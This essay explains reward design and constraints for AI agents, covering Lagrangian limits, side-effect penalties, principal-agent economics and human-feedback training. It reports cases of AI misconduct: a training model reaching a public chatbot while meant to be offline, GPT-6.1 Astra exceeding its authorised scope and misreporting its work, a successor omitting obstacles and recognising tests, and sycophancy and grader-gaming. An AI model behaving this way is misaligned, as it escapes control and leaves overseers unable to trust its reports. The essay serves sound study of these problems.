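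A constraint can limit the expected number of shortcuts per trip. With a limit of 0, the agent never takes the shortcut, however large the reward. With a limit of 0.1, it can take the shortcut on one trip in ten. If the reward is 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the other route, the average reward is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3.

| Shortcut pays | Vases broken in 100 trips: penalty of 5 | Limit of 0 | Limit of 0.1 |
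|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 13 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

A penalty for breaking the vase is better than a limit if the designer could replace the vase for 5. If the shortcut earned a reward of 100, a limit of 0 broken vases would give up 93 in reward to save something worth 5. A designer who thinks no reward could justify breaking the vase needs the limit, or a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain.

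A limit of 0 is often too strict, though. If even the permitted route carries a one-in-a-million risk of knocking over the vase, the only way to meet the limit is to stand still. Designers can allow for accidents with a small positive limit, but a limit on the average doesn't control how the damage is spread across trips. An average of 0.1 vases per trip allows both one broken vase in every ten trips and a thousand broken vases in one trip out of ten thousand.

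### How an agent learns to stay within a limit

The usual mathematical model is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps the cost separate from the reward:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Many algorithms combine them in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ [J_C(π) − d]

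The multiplier λ acts as a penalty for each unit of cost. The agent changes its policy to raise L, while the algorithm adjusts λ according to whether the agent is over the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η [J_C(π) − d])

The number η sets the size of the adjustment. In the original example, let d = 0.1 and η = 0.5, with one trip per round. At λ = 0 the shortcut is worth more, so the agent takes it, and λ rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45. After seven broken vases λ is 3.15, which makes the shortcut worth 6.85, and the agent switches to the permitted route. Its trips now break no vases, which is below the limit, so λ drops by 0.05 per trip until it is below 3 and the shortcut is worth more again. Each broken vase raises λ by as much as nine careful trips lower it, so in the long run the agent takes the shortcut one time in ten, as the limit allows.

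No fixed penalty has this effect. Below 3 the agent always takes the shortcut, above 3 it never does, and at exactly 3 every mixture of the two earns the same total. The multiplier also adapts to the task. If the reward for the shortcut rises to 20, λ rises to about 13 automatically, and the designer only has to decide how many broken vases are acceptable.

The drawback is that the agent learns the limit by exceeding it. An agent that breaks seven vases while learning does no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would break real vases.

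### Fixed penalties and constraints in experiments

In 2019, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards and fragile objects. Ordinary algorithms, trained on reward alone, earned high returns by running into the hazards. Versions that penalized unsafe behavior with an adjustable multiplier earned less but kept that behavior close to the limit on average. A more complex method, designed to respect the limit throughout training, often exceeded it. The comparison shows that the multiplier works, but not that it works better than a well-chosen fixed penalty, because the ordinary algorithms had no penalty at all.

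*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) later tested that directly with language models. The researchers trained one network to score how helpful an answer was and another to score how harmful it was, and a multiplier adjusted the weight on harm during training. For comparison, they trained other models with a range of fixed weights. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and models with moderate weights still did worse overall than the model with the multiplier.

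The advantage probably comes from adjusting the weight on harm during training. A model that often gives harmful answers early in training needs a heavy weight, but the same weight may make it refuse too much once it has improved. However, the limit applied to the harm network's scores, so a model can game it, just as it can game a reward, by giving harmful answers that the network scores wrongly.

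### Taking the forbidden action away

The masks used to speed up learning can also block the shortcut, so that the agent breaks no vases on that route even during training. The designer must be able to recognise the forbidden act in advance, which is easy for "open the valve" because it is a single action. It is harder for breaking a vase, because the same arm movement is harmless in one place and destructive in another. It is harder still for lying, since no word is a lie in every context.

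The limit also has to hold in the real system. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot through a weakness in the handling of internet addresses. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

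OpenAI had therefore already tried to enforce the ban by restricting the action space, and it responded to the failure by tightening the restriction. This kind of limit doesn't depend on the model's training, but it also doesn't train the model to stay offline. If going online would help with a task, training that rewards only results will still reinforce the use of any gap the model finds.

### Penalties for side effects

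A designer who forbids breaking the vase may forget the lamp. *Side-effect penalties* try to cover such omissions by charging the agent for changing its surroundings in general:

R′ = R − β D(s, b)

R is the ordinary reward, s is the current state, b is a baseline state, and D measures how much s differs from b. The weight β determines how heavily that difference is penalized.

If the baseline b is the room as the robot found it, the penalty also covers changes the robot did not cause, so the robot may try to stop people from moving the furniture. If b is the room as it would have been had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, a 2018 paper by Victoria Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers, gives an example. A robot earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks.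 Without the robot the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The researchers avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also based the penalty on which states the robot could no longer reach, so breaking a vase brings a larger penalty than moving it.

Unlike a ban on breaking the vase, which is an end, a general penalty for side effects is a means. The designer does not want the room to stay exactly as it was, and would exempt any change that people welcomed. The designer uses the penalty because they could not list everything to ban, and it can penalize harmless changes or miss harmful ones.

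### What a reward cannot express

Putting a ban in the reward also assumes that some reward can express it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one. A *Markov* reward depends on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier events. In one such task, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one, and its state is only its position.

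A hygiene rule shows why. Suppose a cleaning robot has a red cloth and a blue cloth, and must never use the same one in the kitchen and the bathroom. Either cloth can go in either room. The robot's state tells it only which room it is in, so the reward consists of four numbers:

| Policy | Total reward | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Red in kitchen, blue in bathroom | k_red + b_blue | Yes |
| Blue in kitchen, red in bathroom | k_blue + b_red | Yes |
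| Red in both | k_red + b_red | No |
| Blue in both | k_blue + b_blue | No |

No choice of numbers can make both allowed policies better than both forbidden ones, because each pair contains the same four numbers and so has the same combined total. If each allowed policy earns 10, for example, the forbidden ones earn 20 between them, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

The designer can express the ban exactly by adding the cloth used in the kitchen to the robot's state and penalizing the robot for using the same cloth in the bathroom. Rewarding only the red cloth in the kitchen and the blue cloth in the bathroom would also make the robot obey the rule, but this is a worse solution because it prescribes one of two equally good methods, contrary to the maxim.

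Lying has the same structure. If a language model says "I ran the tests", that is a lie only if it did not run them. A reward based on the model's final message alone cannot penalize the lie without also penalizing the same statement when it is true, so the grader needs a record of what the model did.

To test how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some but not all of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Rules that people care about are not random, so these results don't show how often real bans would cause trouble. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward whenever one exists, but the designer must know exactly how the environment works.

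In one test, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal and had to avoid a fire. On 35 per cent of moves it slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Beside the fire, the agent moved in a safe direction and waited for a slip to carry it onward. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire did not quite produce these policies. The algorithm's reward did, and the agent learned them quickly. But someone had to specify the cautious policies before the algorithm could work out the reward, so the reward encoded details of how to do the task.

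### When a ban fits the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues, whose conditions for the reward hypothesis neither confirm nor refute it, treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible outcomes, including uncertain ones, as Abel and colleagues explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov reward can capture those preferences only if they meet five conditions. The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility:

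- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: roughly, delaying an outcome by one step changes its importance only by the discount factor γ.

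An absolute ban on lying violates continuity. Suppose an honest delivery is best, no delivery is second and a lie is worst. Under the ban, the agent prefers no delivery to a gamble with any chance of a lie, even one in a billion, so no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as no delivery. With a finite penalty, the agent always accepts some risk of lying. If the delivery is worth 7 and the penalty for a lie is a million, the agent will accept a risk of up to about seven in a million.

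The limit of 0.1 on vases violates independence. A designer who sets it rejects taking the shortcut every time, and so prefers the permitted route to the shortcut. By independence, the designer should also prefer the permitted route to a mixture of the two that takes the shortcut one time in ten. But under the constraint, the mixture ranks higher, at 7.3 against 7.

A supporter of the reward hypothesis could say that the goal is at fault. If a gain of 3 justifies breaking one vase in ten trips, the same gain would seem to justify breaking a second. This argument is good when the designer owns the vases and can put a price on them. It is weaker when someone else sets the limit, as when a regulator permits a certain amount of pollution, because the designer then has no price to put in the reward.

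Completeness is also a problem for penalties, because a penalty requires an exchange rate between deliveries and vases, or between helpfulness and honesty. Abel and colleagues note that some philosophers think values such as happiness and justice can't be compared, and they recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, including constraints. With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to set the exchange rate in advance, but still has to choose a limit, which determines how much of one value the agent gives up for the other.

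### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

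The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The shortcut example has the same tension, since a larger reward for finishing the task makes a fixed penalty for overstepping less of a deterrent. That may not be what went wrong here, as OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause, and a constraint might also have failed.

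The release decision worked more like a constraint than a penalty. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work, and its greater persistence did not make up for that.

OpenAI appears to put some of the restriction in the reward. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment improvements in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, from the pretraining data to how the model's work was graded during reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of staying within scope, but Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. How well a model appears to respect limits therefore depends heavily on the test.

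OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so thezvi suspects that the similar scores hide a decline in alignment.

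OpenAI also suggests stating limits in the instructions for each job. Its guide for developers, described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, includes sample instructions for the model to ask when the scope of a task changes substantially and to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Instructions let a user forbid something the designers never considered, without retraining the model. But they work only if the model has already learned in training to obey them, even when disobeying would get the job done.

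## Paying people for results or for methods

Employers also have to choose between rewarding results and rewarding methods. A hospital can pay a doctor for each patient who recovers, or for following treatment guidelines. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*. The hospital (the principal) relies on a doctor (the agent) who has different interests, and it can't observe everything the doctor does or knows. They call the results *outputs* and the worker's effort and methods *inputs*.

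Paying for output leaves the worker free to choose the method, but it also makes the worker's pay depend on luck. Most people dislike that risk, so an employer who pays for output has to offer more on average. In a standard model, which Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, uses as a benchmark, the best share of each extra unit of output to pay the worker is:

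α = 1 / (1 + rC″σ²)

Here r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to measured output. If rC″ and σ² are both 1, the worker should receive half the value of each extra unit. If σ² rises to 3, the share falls to a quarter. A worker who doesn't mind risk has r = 0 and should receive the full value.

### Effort moves to whatever the employer measures

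That formula assumes a job with one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills in the tests.

Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week to divide between tested skills and curiosity, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. On a fixed salary, the teacher splits the time evenly, for a total value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A bonus for test scores moves all 10 hours to tested skills, which lowers the total to √10, or about 3.16. The bonus would leave the school worse off unless it also got the teacher to work more than 20 hours a week.

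Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. The case for rewarding one task gets weaker as competing tasks become harder to measure. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

An employer can also restrict what workers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat these restrictions as substitutes for incentives, most useful when performance is hard to measure. An employer can let a salesperson on commission do some private business during working hours, because the commission already gives them a reason to sell. An official on a fixed wage lacks that incentive, so the employer needs stricter rules.

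A measure can misdirect a worker's effort even in a job with one task. In George Baker's 1992 model, the measure reflects the value of effort better in some situations than in others, and the worker puts effort into the wrong ones. For example, a salesperson might have time to call only one of two customers. The first would bring in 1,000 in revenue and 400 in profit, and the second 1,200 in revenue and 100 in profit. A commission on revenue favours the second call. Revenue and profit might still rise and fall together over the year, so past records would make revenue look like a good measure.

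Employers can use their own judgment of the work to correct for flaws in an objective measure. But workers have to trust the employer to judge fairly, since the employer could save money by denying a bonus they have earned. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) found that better objective measures can sometimes justify relying more on judgment, because they make the working relationship more valuable and so give the employer more to lose by breaking its word.

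### Who knows the best method

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for a disease. Treatment A is right for 70 per cent of patients and treatment B for the rest, and the doctor can tell which one a patient needs. If the clinic pays the doctor for giving A, 70 per cent of patients recover. If it pays for recoveries, all of them could recover.

Paying for recoveries costs more, though. The right treatment may fail, costing the doctor money through no fault of their own, so the clinic has to offer higher average pay. It also has to check who recovered. Suppose the clinic considers these extra costs equal in value to five recoveries per 100 patients. Paying for recoveries is then worthwhile, because it can produce up to 30 more. But if A is right for 98 per cent of patients, paying for recoveries can add at most two, and the clinic should pay for A.

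The doctor's skill matters too. A doctor who chooses correctly for only 60 per cent of patients, and acts on those choices, would cure fewer people than one who gave everyone A.

Prendergast illustrates the general argument with a construction company that knows how to do business in Canada but not in Armenia. In Canada, headquarters makes most of the decisions and pays the local manager a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit, because it doesn't know which decisions to ask for.

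In his model, the worker knows how much each activity would produce, and the employer knows only the averages. Suppose two activities look equally good to the employer, and their returns are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Letting the worker choose the better one adds σ/√π to output on average. If σ is 10, the gain is about 5.6 with two activities and 8.5 with three. If measuring output costs 7 more than watching the worker, the employer should pay for output when there are three activities but not when there are two.

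This could explain a pattern that the standard formula gets wrong. The formula predicts that pay will depend less on output where luck matters more, but all three studies of sharecroppers that Prendergast lists found the opposite. So did three of five studies of franchising, and the other two found no clear relationship. The evidence on executives is mixed. These studies compare existing contracts, so other differences between risky and stable businesses may explain some of the pattern.

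In complex jobs, employers' limited knowledge of what workers should do favors paying for output, but the difficulty of measuring output weighs against it. Prendergast's 1999 survey reported the prediction that employers will seldom use explicit performance pay for complex jobs, because workers can shift effort to whatever the pay scheme rewards. His 2002 model implies that output pay becomes more useful as the number of possible activities grows. Both can be right, because the later argument requires a good overall measure of output. Prendergast says his result can reverse if measures are easier to distort in unfamiliar settings, for instance if the Armenian manager can disguise losses in the accounts.

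Paying for output can also discourage workers from taking risks. In *Initiative*, Chade and Swinkels (2025) consider an academic who can choose a safe project or an ambitious one that may produce nothing. A year without results is evidence of low effort, but also of an ambitious project. Under certain conditions, the best contract therefore punishes failure less, and pays less for middling results and more for great ones.

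### A trial in Indian maternity care

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of pay in rural Karnataka, a state in southern India. They analysed data from 135 private maternity-care providers who had been randomly assigned to three groups. The input group could earn money for following guidelines, and the output group could earn it for low rates of haemorrhage after birth, sepsis, pre-eclampsia and newborn death. The control group had no performance pay, but all three groups received the same guidelines. The researchers measured care and health by interviewing 2,895 new mothers.

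| | Input contract | Output contract | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 38 | 53 | 44 |
| Change in haemorrhage rate, compared with controls | −8.4 points | −7.4 points | – |
| Average performance payment (rupees) | 13,850 | 56,812 | – |

Both contracts reduced the haemorrhage rate by about a fifth or more from the control group's 36.5 per cent. The difference between the two contracts was not statistically significant. The other three health outcomes did not clearly change under either contract. Providers under both contracts were more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding.

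The output payments were about four times as large, although both contracts had the same maximum. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect compensation for risk, but they set the payment formulas in advance, so the gap doesn't show how much extra the providers would have demanded for taking on that risk. A provider whose patients had no haemorrhages would have earned only 29,750 rupees for that outcome, so at least 27,000 rupees of the average output payment must have been for the other outcomes, which had not clearly improved. A better formula might have cost much less, and the researchers warn against applying the cost comparison to other contracts.

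Skill seemed to matter under output pay, where providers with advanced qualifications had haemorrhage rates 9 percentage points lower than less qualified ones. *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary of the trial by the research organisation J-PAL, puts the gap at 11 points. Qualifications made no significant difference in the input group. The highly qualified providers on output contracts were also more likely to report trying new strategies. The published version, *Different strokes for different folks* (Miller, Mohanan and colleagues, 2021), says only that the more qualified providers "may have performed better" under output contracts. This fits the example of the two treatments, but the comparison is within a group of 53.

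Effort also shifted, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. Providers on output contracts gave mothers less advice about caring for newborns, even though they could earn a bonus if no newborn died. Many believed that newborn deaths depended mostly on what happened at home. Providers on input contracts, who were paid for the advice itself, did not cut back on it.

### Students and forecasters

Rewarding inputs raised test scores more than rewarding outputs in an experiment with schoolchildren. Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs*, studied 45 classes in Mumbai and Pune that used maths software. Some students earned rewards for mastering the learning modules (input rewards) and others for their scores on a test at the end of the unit (output rewards). A second test, with no reward, measured what they had learned. Students with input rewards scored 0.58 standard deviations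 above the control group and 0.34 above students with output rewards. Each gain of 0.1 standard deviations cost about $0.32 per student with input rewards and $0.60 with output rewards.

All the students had to work through the same modules, so they had little opportunity to find a better method, but they could choose how hard to work. The input rewards also came sooner and were especially effective for students who strongly preferred immediate rewards. Since a student had to master a module to earn the full reward, the payment was closer to a reward for reaching a subgoal than to payment for studying in a prescribed way.

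Hirshleifer also describes experiments by economist Roland Fryer, published in 2011. Paying students for performance on quizzes about assigned books improved their results by about 0.14 standard deviations, while rewards for output had no detectable effect. These were separate experiments, so they don't compare the two kinds of reward directly. Paying for inputs is not always better. Hirshleifer cites studies in which hourly wages, which reward time spent, were less effective than paying workers for each unit they produced.

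In a forecasting tournament, judging people by results worked better than judging them by their methods. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Researchers gave them the same training in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on their methods, or equally on both. The methods score was based on other forecasters' ratings of their explanations and on habits that had been linked to accuracy in earlier years.

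The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. The average forecasts of the group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for the group judged on methods and 0.30 for the group judged on both. The gap between the accuracy and methods groups grew during the season. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller.

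This is close to what Sutton and Barto recommend. The forecasters judged on accuracy knew the recommended methods but could depart from them without losing points. However, the forecasters judged on their methods wrote more persuasive explanations, which led readers to change a forecast 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the group judged on accuracy. An employer who wants workers to teach each other might therefore reward good explanations as a separate result.

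### How far the comparison with trained agents goes

The comparison between paying people and rewarding AI systems works best for problems of measurement. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a badly specified reward to an incomplete contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten. Reward designers also fail to think of everything, and some of what they want is too hard to measure. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

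*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this problem as a reward that covers only some of the things the designer cares about. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the work of Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker directly to AI systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their results don't depend on the agent disliking risk. The problem arises whenever the employer can't measure the full value of the work.

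Prendergast's argument about knowledge also applies to training an agent, with one important difference. His worker already knows which activity is best, but an untrained agent has to find out by trial and error, which may take too long if success is rare.

The argument about wage risk does not apply to a standard reinforcement learning agent, because the agent maximizes its expected return. This makes r zero in the formula for the best share, so the designer can reward the full value of the result however much luck is involved. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an employer could do something similar by selling the whole project to a worker who doesn't mind risk and can afford to buy it. The worker would then keep all the returns. Luck still makes training slower, because the agent needs more attempts to tell a good method from a lucky one.

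A trained agent also doesn't get tired or prefer leisure, unless the designer penalizes its actions. But its limits can still force it to neglect one thing for another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares competing tasks in economic models with the limits on which combinations of qualities an AI system can produce. For example, a language model that must answer in 100 words and is rewarded for each fact may leave out the warnings, much as the teacher neglected curiosity to raise test scores.

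The fixed wage works for teachers who will teach well without a bonus, but it has no good equivalent in reward design. An agent can't learn to do better from a reward that is the same whatever it does, so a designer can use this solution only if the agent already behaves well, perhaps because it learned from demonstrations.

Workers also bring their own interests to a job, whereas the designer chooses what a trained agent is rewarded for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say this seems to make the designer and agent cooperative, since they share a goal in principle. But a badly specified reward gives the agent a different goal, so designers can't avoid the principal-agent problem just by building the agent themselves.

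People also have the advantage over trained agents of understanding much of what a contract leaves out. Someone hired to move boxes quickly would normally walk around a vase, even if nobody had mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that law and shared culture fill such gaps, and they recommend research into how an AI system could learn to fill them as people do.

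## Human preference judgments as rewards for manner

People notice many things about behaviour that a designer would struggle to write into a reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, designers ask people which of two behaviours they prefer and train a program on their answers. But people may prefer a behaviour for how the agent acted as well as for the result, so their answers can bring back the guidance that Sutton and Barto wanted to keep out of the reward.

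### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players in this way. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the total reward predicted by a *reward model*, a neural network that began with random weights.
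2. The program showed a person two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The person said which was better, or that they were equal or impossible to compare.
3. The program adjusted the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The reward model predicts each answer from the difference in reward between the clips:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards for the steps in clip A. The predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50 per cent when the gap is 0, 75 per cent when it is 1.10, and 90 per cent when it is 2.20. Training lowers −log P for the clip the person chose. This loss is 0.29 if the model gave that clip a 75 per cent chance. If the model gave it a 25 per cent chance, the loss is 1.39 and the model changes more.

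A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged success by watching.

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

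### When the manner is what people want

A reward for backflips follows the principle, even though it depends on how the robot moves, because the flip is an end rather than a means. Someone who wants a backflip would still want one if the robot found an easier way to end up on its feet. The reward leaves the robot free to find the joint movements that produce the flip.

Manner can also depend on what has already happened. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a robot that learned from 300 comparisons to flip twice in each jump. A reward model based only on the present moment failed because it could not count rotations. The cleaning robot with two cloths had the same problem.

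It is harder to say what people want from a written answer. On one view, the text is the product, so its tone and honesty are part of what the reader wants. Someone who asks for a letter of condolence wants a warm one, and would not accept a cold letter even if it were better in other ways.

On another view, raters often reward signs of quality. A rater may prefer an answer with references because they suggest that someone checked the facts. The rater would no longer want the references if the model had invented them, so they were a means to accuracy. Similarly, a rater may prefer a confident answer about a medicine's safe dose because the tone suggests that the answer is correct. The same feature can be an end for one request and a means for another, and a comparison records only which answer the rater chose.

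### Raters judge decisions as well as results

Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step. A rater sees two clips of two steps, both starting four steps from the exit. In the first, the agent ends two steps from the exit, and in the second, six. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a rater who counted only the rewards would call them equal, although the agent in the first is plainly doing better.

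Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. When moves have predictable results, it is:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state under the best policy, which here is the negative of the number of steps to the exit. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4.

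To test this, they taught people a game in which a delivery van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They then collected 1,812 comparisons between short clips, made by 50 people. The regret formula gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57 per cent (an average prediction loss of 0.57), compared with 54 per cent (0.62) for rewards alone and 50 per cent (0.69) for guessing. Regret explained the choices better than rewards alone, but neither formula predicted them well, and the test used a single small game.

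If people do judge this way, their answers contain advice about method. A rater who marks an agent down for heading away from the exit relies on their own idea of the best route. If they don't know about a shortcut, they may mark down the first step towards it. Most backgammon experts of the 1980s would probably have marked TD-Gammon down for splitting its back checkers.

Good advice of this kind need not change the goal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a reward model learns from people who judge by regret. Without errors, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. With no discounting and predictable moves, that equals the true reward plus a potential-based reward:

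A*(s, a) = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The raters have in effect supplied a perfect potential, so the best policy stays the same and the agent learns it faster.

But a real reward model makes errors. If these errors add up to a positive reward around a loop, the policy that maximizes the learned reward circles forever, as with the waypoint bonus. In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared agents that maximized the total learned reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

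Christiano and colleagues told their raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Even so, raters of the driving game Enduro tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. Random driving seldom passes a car, so the agent trained on their answers beat one that learned from the game's own score with a similar algorithm. For a four-legged robot, raters were instructed to put standing upright ahead of speed. Their comparisons worked better than ones generated from the task's true reward. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, but both suggest that advice on method was useful.

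People's feedback can also depend on what the learner did before. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, people gave feedback from −50 to 50. The dog behaved in a fixed way for two rounds, and in the third it always took a safe but indirect route. These are the average scores for the first step of that route:

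| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: took the same indirect route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise, much as Skinner changed what he rewarded as the pigeon improved. No fixed reward for the step can match all three responses. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treated the feedback as a judgment of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour, and used it to adjust the policy directly. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that this algorithm can learn poor behaviour, and proposed a version that it proved would converge.

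A designer can influence what raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) moved people towards judging either rewards or decisions by training them or showing them the relevant figures. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, the training no longer worked for one of the two ways of judging, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

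The distinction between judging results and judging actions matters less for most language models, because raters usually compare single answers. It matters more in longer conversations, where a model may ask a useful question before it has solved the user's problem. A rater who prefers that reply is judging how likely it is to help, which is close to approving an action before its results are known.

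### How style can outweigh a correct answer

Suppose raters compare answers to factual questions. If two answers differ only in that one is correct, raters choose the correct one 75 per cent of the time, because they can't always tell. They also choose a longer answer over a shorter one 65 per cent of the time, and a confident answer over a hesitant one 65 per cent of the time. The preference formula turns these figures into reward gaps of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for correctness and ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for each feature of style. If the effects simply add up, the rewards are:

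| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, long and confident | 2.34 |
| Wrong, long and confident | 1.24 |
| Correct, short and hesitant | 1.10 |
| Wrong, short and hesitant | 0 |

The long, confident wrong answer scores higher than the correct answer that is neither long nor confident. A model that knows the answer still scores highest by giving it at length and confidently. The problem arises when style reduces accuracy. Sounding confident adds 0.62 to the score, so training would favour it even if it lowered the model's chance of being correct by 50 percentage points, which would reduce the expected score by only 0.55.

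Better checking would help more than telling raters to ignore style. If raters could spot the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, correctness would be worth 2.94, and the two features together could not outweigh it.

In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues rewarded language models for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement they got from training on human preferences. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that preference training could make a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. Human preference judgments can therefore reward an argument for being confident or well organised even when it is wrong.

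The most closely studied bias is *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises evidence that people and reward models sometimes prefer a polished, agreeable answer to a correct one that contradicts the user. It also cites tests in which sycophancy increased with model size and with more preference training. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, finds that the effect of model size varies between studies.

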